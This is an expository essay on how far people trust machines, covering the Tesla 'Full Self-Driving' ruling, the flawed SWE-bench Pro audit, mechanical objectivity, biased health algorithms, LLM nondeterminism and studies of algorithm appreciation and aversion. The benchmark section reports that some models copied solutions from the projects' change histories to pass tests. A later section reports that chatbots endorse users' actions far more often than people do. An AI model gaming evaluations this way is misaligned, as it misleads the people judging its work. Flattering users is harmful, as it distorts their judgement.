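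An administrative law judge rejected this defence and, according to Electrek, ruled that the name "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalties, and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using that name in its California marketing, and had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV announced on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had avoided the suspension. Later that month, KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reported that the company had sued to challenge the ruling.

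The ruling concerns whether the names were misleading, not how many drivers watched the road less because of them. Measuring that effect would require comparing drivers who had the same software under different names. The placebo experiments give some reason to doubt that adding "(Supervised)" will change expectations much, although they used word-unscrambling and letter-recognition tasks, which are very different from driving.

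### Benchmark scores as reputation

An AI model's reputation now depends partly on its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Developers publish their models' scores, and a manager choosing a coding assistant may rely on them because she can rarely run hundreds of programming tasks herself.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, with SWE-bench Pro. It considered the older benchmark contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its material in training. In SWE-bench Pro, a model has to make a change to real software, and hidden tests then check the result. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

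OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July after an audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each of these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

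Broken tasks can make a model look worse or better than it is. Some hidden tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete code. Some instructions also pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks and fails 144. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. By the agents' count, tests that checked too little were the main flaw in only about 30 tasks, so the model passed at least 26 others despite overly strict tests or faulty instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required or had access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'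 records of past changes.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% could have passed anywhere from 72% to 100% of the rest. A five-point difference between two models is about 37 tasks, far fewer than the number of broken tasks, so it is weak evidence of which model writes better code.

The audit may have missed some faults, because the agents and engineers examined only the tasks the filter had flagged. OpenAI also has an interest in which benchmarks people use, since its own models compete on them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some independent support. It reports an audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

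### When reputation is a reasonable guide

Most people have to rely on reputation because they will never see enough outputs to rule out rare errors themselves. Reputation can pool the experience of many users. A thousand clerks who have each processed 200 invoices have seen 200,000 between them, enough to reveal errors too rare for most of them to see on their own.

A system's reputation can reflect its performance only if the clerks who use it notice and report errors, and buyers hear about those reports. Ten reviews that repeat the maker's press release add no information from actual use. An independent test with published failures deserves more weight, particularly if the test cases resemble the buyer's own.

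Even a well-earned reputation can mislead when people carry it over to a different task. The Edinburgh students seem to have partly avoided this. Bouyzourn and Birch found that the students trusted ChatGPT more for summarising (3.05 out of 5) than for finding sources (2.19), where it was known to invent references.

Reputation can also pass from one system or version to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable systems. A product may keep its name while its software changes. The Patriot missile system kept its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War after the conditions in which it had earned that reputation had changed.

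A change in the population can mislead people even if the machine performs as before. Suppose a diagnostic system correctly flags 90% of people who have a disease and clears 90% of those who do not. A specialist clinic uses it on patients, 30% of whom have the disease, and a screening programme uses it on the general public, 1% of whom do.

| Per 1,000 people | Have the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
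|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Screening programme | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

At the clinic, a doctor would learn from experience that about four alarms in five are correct. If she moved to the screening programme and trusted each alarm as much as before, she would greatly overtrust the system, because only one alarm in twelve there is correct.

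## Where the idea of the objective machine comes from

Apart from the reputation of any particular product or maker, people commonly expect machines in general to be objective. The word combines three claims: that a machine is neutral (it has no interests and favours nobody), consistent (it treats like cases alike) and infallible (it makes no mistakes). A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is neutral and consistent, because it favours no cook and adds the same 50 grams to every bag of flour, but all its readings are wrong.

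### Cameras and X-rays

In the eighteenth century, the makers of scientific atlases (books of standard images of organs, plants and the like) took pride in using their judgement to choose or compose a typical specimen. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) describes how scientists came to distrust this judgement in the later nineteenth century. They feared that an artist would beautify a specimen, or that they themselves would distort it to fit a favourite theory. The ideal that followed, which Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity, was that an instrument should record nature without anyone selecting, interpreting or improving the result.

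Scientists admired cameras and self-recording instruments partly because they never tired. They also liked that a machine could not choose, which Daston and Galison call "freedom from will". Mechanical objectivity was therefore mainly an ideal of neutrality, and some scientists accepted uglier pictures to meet it. In his 1927 atlas, Erwin Christeller left the tattered edges of tissue samples in the images, which showed readers that nobody had tidied them.

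Mechanically made images still involved human choices, though these were harder to see. In 1878, Francis Galton described exposing a single photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals, to get a typical criminal face without an artist's bias. The camera blended the faces mechanically, but people had chosen the portraits. By the middle of the twentieth century, some atlas makers openly relied on judgement again. A 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings encouraged readers to train their eye until they could diagnose at a glance.

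The early history of X-rays shows how a belief in neutrality can turn into a belief in infallibility. Around 1900, American surgeons worried that patients would use X-ray images against them in malpractice suits. The image changed with the positions of the tube, the plate and the limb, so a careless or dishonest operator could make a deformity look worse. Rudolf Grashey, who completed an atlas of normal X-rays in 1905, knew that the images could miss parts of the body and contain marks that matched nothing in it. Yet many people assumed that a photograph must be accurate because nobody had drawn it. One doctor rightly protested that "usefulness and infallibility are not identical", and predicted that lawyers would claim perfect accuracy for X-rays and that some juries would believe them.

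### Numbers as protection for officials

Governments had their own reasons for wanting to replace judgement with rules. In his 1995 history *Trust in Numbers*, Porter argues that strict quantitative rules arise from political and social pressure rather than from officials' wish to imitate the success of physics. Professions can use their discretion when outsiders trust them, but otherwise have to show that they merely followed a procedure.

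*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) illustrates this with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936, the law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. The methods were loose at first, and the congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts. But electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to the hearings. They made the Corps explain how it forecast freight traffic and why it had chosen a particular interest rate, and the engineers found it hard to defend a figure as their professional judgement.

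Rivalry between agencies added to the pressure. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and their methods of measuring benefits gave contradictory results. They fought openly for more than a decade, and afterwards the government pushed for uniform methods.

Porter argues that an official can gain from using a number even if it is no more accurate than the official's own judgement, because the official can use it to rebut accusations of favouritism. He describes the authority of cost-benefit analysis as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence", since people accept the economists' figures because they assume the economists had no freedom to shape them. A caseworker who can point to a risk score has similar protection. However, the railways could question the Corps's assumptions in public, whereas a claimant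 often cannot see how a private company's software produced the score.

### Big data and search engines

In the 2000s, people began to place the same hopes in very large data sets. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) include a "mythology" in their definition of big data, the widespread belief that large data sets offer a higher form of knowledge, with an aura of truth, objectivity and accuracy. They object that researchers still choose which variables to count, and that millions of records need not be representative. Large data sets also contain many coincidences. One analyst found a strong correlation between an American share index and butter production in Bangladesh. A researcher who tests 1,000 unrelated quantities against the index at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 to show a significant correlation by chance.

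*Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth*, a Project DISCO blog reply to a talk by Crawford, calls the myth a strawman. But in 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, came very close to stating it when he wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". One editor's provocation is little evidence of how many people agreed with him, but psychologists have since studied that question by measuring the belief directly.

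Companies have a commercial reason to encourage the belief that machines are objective. Gillespie's 2014 essay *The Relevance of Algorithms* uses the term "the promise of algorithmic objectivity" for a provider's practice of presenting the technical character of its algorithm as an assurance of impartiality, and defending that claim when people complain about the results. Google regularly said that it did not manipulate its search results, but it filtered out sexual images for children and acted on complaints about a racist picture of Michelle Obama. Both decisions are easy to defend, but people made them. Newspapers base their claim to objectivity on their journalists' training and professional norms, while a search engine's claim depends much more on the idea that nobody intervened in the results.

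### Neutrality and the choice of target

A machine is neutral in the limited sense that it has no career to advance or relatives to favour. But its builders must choose what it predicts, and their choice can favour some people over others. The best-known demonstration is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They studied commercial software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as more nursing support and appointments.

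The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. This seemed reasonable because sick people usually cost more, and the software did not use race as an input. But Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one hospital and found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer access to care was one likely reason. If one of two equally ill people has trouble getting to a doctor, that person costs less and receives a lower score.

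Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify. At the score that triggered automatic selection, which only the top 3% of patients reached, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

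The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. When a model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, they made up 26.7%. The software's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. The new target reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

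The original software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a buyer who tested it only on costs would have found nothing wrong. The new target, a count of recorded illnesses, also disadvantages people with poor access to care, because it misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. But the manufacturer had written down its original target, so researchers could test it and propose another. It is much harder to find out what a doctor has in mind when she decides which patients need help most.

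### Consistency and the case for formulas

Of the claims made for machine objectivity, consistency has the best evidence. A simple formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, while experts often disagree with each other. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical cases. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%.

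The argument for consistency is moral as well as practical. In an interview with Adam Florin in *The Greatest Number*, Porter warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who receives benefits by their own sense of need. They may favour people close to them, even unintentionally, and anyone who seems different is likely to do badly. Porter says a rule that nobody can bend offers "a kind of equality".

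Formulas also tend to predict at least as well as experts. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information informally, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. The formula did as well or better in nearly all of them. Decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew the same conclusion from 136 studies. In a fuller analysis of those studies, published in 2000, 63 favoured the formula, eight favoured the expert and 65 showed similar results for both. The experts' training and experience made no measurable difference to the results.

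The average advantage of statistical methods is not large, and it varies across settings. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgement in the few studies available, and that differences usually involved a trade-off between clearing more patients and missing more diagnoses. Doctors may have information that the rules lack. In the larger comparison, the experts in the eight studies that favoured them had also received more data than the formula.

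Meehl did not think that formulas could replace human observation. The inputs in these studies included interviewers' ratings, and the question was whether a person or a formula should combine them. He also gave a famous example of when to override a formula. A formula predicts, with 90% confidence, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Someone who knows this should ignore the prediction, because the injury is decisive and the formula does not take it into account. However, people who are free to override a formula may treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

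Part of a formula's advantage comes from consistency alone. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg built a formula from each clinician's own diagnoses and found that it was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formula had no extra knowledge, but it applied the clinician's usual reasoning the same way every time. The size of this gain depends on two parts of the error:

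mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the answers are off on average, and variance (the square of the standard deviation) is how much they scatter around that average. Suppose the right premium for a policy is £1,000. Individual underwriters' quotes average £1,000 with a standard deviation of £300, while a formula always gives £1,200.

| | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
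|---|---|---|---|
| One underwriter | £0 | £300 | 90,000 |
| Formula | £200 | £0 | 40,000 |
| Average of four independent underwriters | £0 | £150 | 22,500 |

The formula is better than a single underwriter by this measure, even though every customer pays £200 too much. A customer who doubts the price gains nothing by asking the formula again, but could average quotes from four underwriters, whose mistakes would partly cancel out. But a constant error is easy to correct once somebody has found it, and the insurer could subtract £200 from every price. Nineteenth-century astronomers made a similar correction for observers who habitually pressed the button early or late when a star crossed a wire, adjusting each person's times by a fixed amount called the "personal equation".

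Consistency can also preserve an injustice. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program that imitated its staff's past decisions about which applicants to interview. The program marked down women and people with names that did not look European. In *A blot on the profession* (1988), Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported that as many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The program treated like cases alike, but it counted two applicants with the same grades and different names as different cases. Even a perfectly consistent machine depends on somebody's choices about which differences matter, and those choices undermine the claim that it is neutral.

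### Infallibility

Meehl's evidence does not support the idea that machines make no mistakes. A formula that is right 70% of the time is a better guide than an expert who is right 60% of the time, but it is still wrong in three cases out of ten. Few people would say machines are infallible if asked directly, though the legal presumption that computers work properly comes close to this in practice. More often, people infer infallibility from the other two claims, as the surgeons feared juries would do with X-rays. But a machine that has no motive to lie and always gives the same answer can still be wrong every time.

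The good reason to follow a formula is that someone has tested it on similar cases and found it more accurate than the alternative. The same test results would be an equally good reason to follow a person's judgment.

### Language models

None of the three claims holds for large language models, not even consistency, where simple formulas do best. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each one partly at random from the likely candidates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most probable token, so identical questions should get identical answers.

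In practice it often does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

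The answers differ because computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the system ran more slowly.

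That repair makes a model consistent only when the wording is identical. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), by Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, tested two OpenAI models from 2024 on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 100 times in each of several wordings. Saying "please" instead of giving an order made the models more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, though the differences largely cancelled out across the whole set. Newer models may be more consistent. But even if differences cancel out on average, two benefit claimants in the same circumstances could get different advice because they describe their situation in different words. A formula that requires the same six numbers from each claimant avoids this problem.

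Chatbots lack neutrality for much the same reason the health software did: developers choose what to reward in training. They often reward answers that human raters approve of, and people like to hear that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. Two neighbours in a dispute could each describe it to the same chatbot and come away more convinced of their own case.

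As for infallibility, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these are not everyday error rates. But a buyer who compared only the share of correct answers would have preferred the older model, which was wrong nearly three times as often.

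## Whether belief in machine objectivity changes what people do

A person can believe that machines are neutral, consistent and infallible without following their recommendations. A benefits officer may think a risk score is free of favouritism and still overrule it because she knows the family. To find out whether the belief leads to over-reliance, researchers have to measure the belief and the behaviour separately, then test whether the two are correlated.

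### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is accurate and impartial because it is a machine. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed it in 2008 as part of a theory of how features of a screen affect what people believe. Waddell (2025), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, quotes Sundar's example of a machine that chooses news stories. A reader who uses the shortcut concludes that "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias", without asking who wrote the selection rules.

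Researchers measure the heuristic by asking people how far they agree with general statements, such as that a machine does a task more objectively than a person would. *Machine heuristic* (2024) describes a scale of seven such statements, developed through three surveys with 1,129 people in total. It also identifies six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, fair, rigid, superfluous and complex. Fairness is only one of these, so a person might score highly mainly because they think machines are skilled and fast. Even if high scorers rely on machines more, a belief in impartiality may not be the reason.

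*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. In the study, which looked at content moderation, people who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. Someone who thinks human moderators are politically biased may welcome an automated one without evidence that it is better.

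In 2019, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim linked the belief to a practical decision. They had 160 people book a flight through an online agent, either a machine or a human, and measured how willing they were to give it their credit card number. People who held the machine heuristic more strongly were more likely to disclose the number to the machine, but no more likely to disclose it to the human. If they had been more trusting in general, they should have been more open with both. This is good evidence that the belief can matter, but the study was about trusting an agent to keep information private, and a person may trust a machine with a card number and still doubt its medical advice.

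### Recent studies of impartiality

More recent research mostly measures trust or acceptance. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults a fact-checker that was either human or AI. It judged stories by checking evidence, by looking for typical features of fake news, or by a method it did not explain. People trusted the fact-checker more if the interface triggered the positive machine heuristic in them. But the researchers did not assign people to hold the belief, so something else, such as a general liking for technology, could have raised both the belief and the trust.

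In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) avoided that problem by telling people directly whether an AI was consistent. He asked 793 Swiss university students about a fictional AI that decides, without human involvement, whether to convict someone of a minor assault. In some versions, the AI always reached the same decision given the same course of events, and in others it did not. Schenk also varied whether the AI could empathise with the accused and the victim.

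Consistency raised acceptance of the AI judge by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and empathy raised it by 0.45. Students who placed more value on relationships with other people cared more about empathy. It raised acceptance by about 0.70 points for a student one point above the average on that measure and by 0.18 for a student one point below. Students with more interest in technology did not care significantly more about consistency. Most participants rated all four versions of the AI, which probably drew their attention to the differences between them.

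Schenk's results suggest that people value consistency in a machine, but not enough to make up for a lack of empathy in a criminal trial. The results do not show whether the students would have spotted a wrongful conviction. A person may object to an AI judge in principle and still assume that its verdict in a given case is correct.

Knowing how a system works may weaken trust in it. In the Edinburgh survey, Bouyzourn and Birch found that students who said they understood large language models rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for those who did not or were unsure. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the students judged their own understanding. Bouyzourn and Birch did not ask the students whether they thought ChatGPT was impartial or test whether they caught its mistakes.

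### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema concerns machines' errors more than their impartiality. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues developed the idea in 2002 from experiments in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Before using an automated aid, participants expected it to do better than a human one, but after seeing its mistakes they tended to rely on themselves. The researchers proposed that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so they notice and remember its errors.

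In 2015, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire that splits the schema into two parts. The first is high expectations, the belief that automated systems rarely make mistakes and that nobody has reason to question their decisions. The second is all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system that makes one mistake is broken or useless. A radiographer who had high expectations but rejected all-or-none thinking would check her software too little at first, but would keep using it after an error. A colleague who held both beliefs might switch it off after the same error.

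### Algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether people prefer algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The experimenters told one group that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and the other that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average.

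The mean weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 pounds with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one. Individuals varied much more than the two means did, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.35 respectively. If the weights followed a bell curve, a random person from the algorithm group would have given the advice more weight than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time.

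The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect and participants would have done best to adopt it. Both groups used it too little, so the greater reliance under the algorithm label was not overtrust here, and it brought participants closer to the right answer.

Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs and 286 predicted how attractive one person would find another. When they asked 199 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

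### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how seeing an algorithm perform affects people's willingness to rely on it. Participants saw a statistical algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

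Dietvorst and colleagues report that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their results do not show a general dislike of algorithms, though others often cite them as evidence of one. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the algorithm's forecasts chose to rely on them more often than on the human's.

| | Logg and colleagues | Dietvorst and colleagues |
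|---|---|---|
| Evidence of past performance | None in the weight-guessing task | Some participants watched the algorithm make forecasts |
| Main comparison | Identical advice with a human or algorithm label | The algorithm's forecasts against the participant's own or another person's |
| What participants did | Revised an estimate as far as they liked | Chose one forecaster to determine their payment |
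| Main result | People gave the algorithm's advice more weight | People who had watched the algorithm chose it less often |

Differences in measurement alone could produce part of the disagreement. Suppose a forecaster gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a colleague's a weight of 0.30. By Logg's measure, she prefers the algorithm. But she still gives her own first estimate a weight of 0.55, so she would probably choose it over the algorithm's if she had to pick one. A researcher who saw only that choice might conclude that she was averse to algorithms, when she was overconfident in her own judgment.

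### How an error can reverse a preference

The perfect automation schema can account for both results. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine is sound and errs 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and errs half the time. Before she sees it work, she expects it to be right

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 94%

of the time. She expects a human colleague to be right 80% of the time, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had seen him get eight cases right out of ten. She therefore prefers the machine, as Logg's participants did.

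Now each makes one mistake. A sound machine would rarely err, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this one is sound falls to

(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 15%.

| | Expected accuracy beforehand | Expected accuracy after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 94% | 57% |
| Human colleague | 80% | 73% |

Her preference has reversed, even though she updated correctly given what she believed. Her mistake was to leave out the possibility that a machine could err 10% of the time, work as designed and still be better than her colleague. Three correct outputs in a row would put the machine ahead again, at about 79%, but she will not see them if she has stopped using it.

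Forecasting is especially likely to disappoint someone who thinks this way, because almost every forecast is at least slightly wrong. However, people may also abandon an algorithm because they expect a person to learn from a mistake and a fixed formula to repeat it, and they are often right. Some people also do not react to errors as the schema predicts. Logg and colleagues cite experiments on logic problems in which participants still preferred an "expert system" after seeing it err. In the Georgia Tech evacuation, everyone followed the robot, even those who had just watched it navigate badly.

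### Public decisions and selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands followed algorithms more than human experts in public-sector decisions. In their first study, 605 participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some heard that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second study with 904 people had the same result, but in a third, with 1,345 civil servants, participants were less likely to follow the algorithm.

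These results count against the idea that officials defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. They do not show that officials resist bad advice, since they could follow both sources too often. Skitka's students, by contrast, either had an automated aid or had none, so her experiment measured the full effect of adding one. The first Dutch study could also have missed a small difference. If half of its participants received each kind of prediction and about half of each group followed it, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more.

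The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many of the civil servants would have had reason to be wary, so their caution may not reflect how officials acted before the scandal or how they will act once they have forgotten it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second study, they varied the ethnic background of the teacher predicted to perform poorly. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when that teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human made no significant difference.

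Selective adherence could make an even-handed system produce unequal results. Suppose a system wrongly gives low scores to 20 minority teachers and 20 others. If managers act on 80% of the low scores for minority teachers and 60% of those for the rest, they will act on wrong scores for 16 minority teachers and 12 others. An audit of the scores alone would miss this disparity.

The evidence for selective adherence is still limited, because the third study did not find it among civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. Officials may also have hidden a bias they knew researchers might be looking for, or the second study's result may have been due to chance.

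*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related result from an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust. This is limited evidence of reliance, since an officer who would have patrolled the same street anyway has not changed his decision. The experiment also concerned professional judgement, which may have nothing to do with stereotypes. But officers who accept only advice they already agree with can reject the system's correct advice as well as its errors, and so miss chances to correct their own mistakes.

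### The "Robophobia" argument

Woods argues in *Robophobia* that legal scholars, who usually worry that people will trust machines too much, have neglected the opposite problem, a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. He thinks people should judge an algorithm mainly by whether it does better than the present method, even if it has flaws. If they demand perfection from machines but tolerate mistakes from each other, they will keep relying on human doctors and drivers even when machines would do better.

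Woods cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even when told that the provider was less effective than a machine. In a 2018 survey of over 2,000 patients, only 36% would have agreed to robot-assisted surgery. Schenk cites research in which judges often stopped using algorithms because they did not trust them.

Stronger evidence of a bias comes from experiments that change only what people believe about their partner. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes one in which people played a repeated game where each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Each participant played with a person or a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about which it was or lied. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a bot.

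Woods's road examples are less convincing. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state's governor shut down the test programme, but he made no similar policy change over the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers that year. These totals don't account for distance driven. American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles per death, and Uber's test cars had covered only a few million. One death is too few to establish the cars' death rate, but it was a reasonable ground for stopping to investigate.

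Woods also compares Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance technology engaged to a national average of one per 492,000 miles. People use such systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average American car. A human driver was also supervising. The sevenfold difference is therefore weak evidence of how safely the software drives by itself.

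Other research casts doubt on the idea that people generally dislike machine decisions. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that people often preferred an algorithm to decide, especially when it offered them a benefit over a human. Their preferences depended more on such benefits and drawbacks than on which decision-maker was more accurate. They also tended to keep whichever option was the default.

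The importance of defaults suggests a reply to Woods. Most of his evidence is about whether people would accept a machine, while over-reliance happens after somebody has installed one. Suppose 70% of a city's benefits officers say in a survey that a person should assess claims, but the city buys a scoring system anyway. An officer with a full caseload opens a form where the system has already filled in a decision based on its score. We can infer very little from her survey answer about whether she will check the score. Yasseri and colleagues make the related point that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules.

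Woods accepts that people sometimes over-rely on machines, even ones they distrusted at first. A legislature may therefore reject a system that would make fewer mistakes than its officials, while officials elsewhere approve the mistakes of a system already in use. Making the public less suspicious of algorithms could help with the first problem. To address the second, officials would need enough time to read each file and the authority to change the decision.

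## Autonomation and trust in machines that report their own faults

The clerk who stops checking invoices has to decide for herself whether the program is working. An autonomated machine detects its own faults and stops, which gives people a more specific reason to stop watching it than a good record or a general belief in machines would.

### The loom that stopped itself

The idea goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, the Japanese inventor whose son founded Toyota. Cloth is made of lengthwise threads, the warp, and a crosswise thread, the weft. A power loom that keeps running after a thread breaks produces damaged cloth until somebody notices. According to Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, the power loom Toyoda completed in 1897 stopped automatically when the weft broke or ran out. A model his firm released in 1905 also stopped when a warp thread broke. Because the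 looms didn't need constant watching, one operator could run several.

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did the most to develop Toyota's production system, had seen one worker run up to 20 looms at the Toyoda family's textile company. At the car company, he thought it inefficient for each worker to run only one machine. Toyota's *Section 7. Modernization of Facilities* says that in 1949 the company began trying to have each worker run several machine tools, which it fitted with automatic feeds and small switches that shut them off. The workers then had no time to sharpen their cutting tools, so in 1951 Toyota gave that job to a central department. Like the clerk who filled her day with late deliveries, the workers could not easily have gone back to watching one machine.

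In a handbook that Ohno's team used in its courses, Toyota (1973) explained how autonomation saves money. If a new machine does nine-tenths of a person's work, the company still pays a whole wage for the remaining tenth, which is often just watching the machine. It can remove the watcher and save that wage only if the machine can detect the problems the watcher would have noticed and stop itself.

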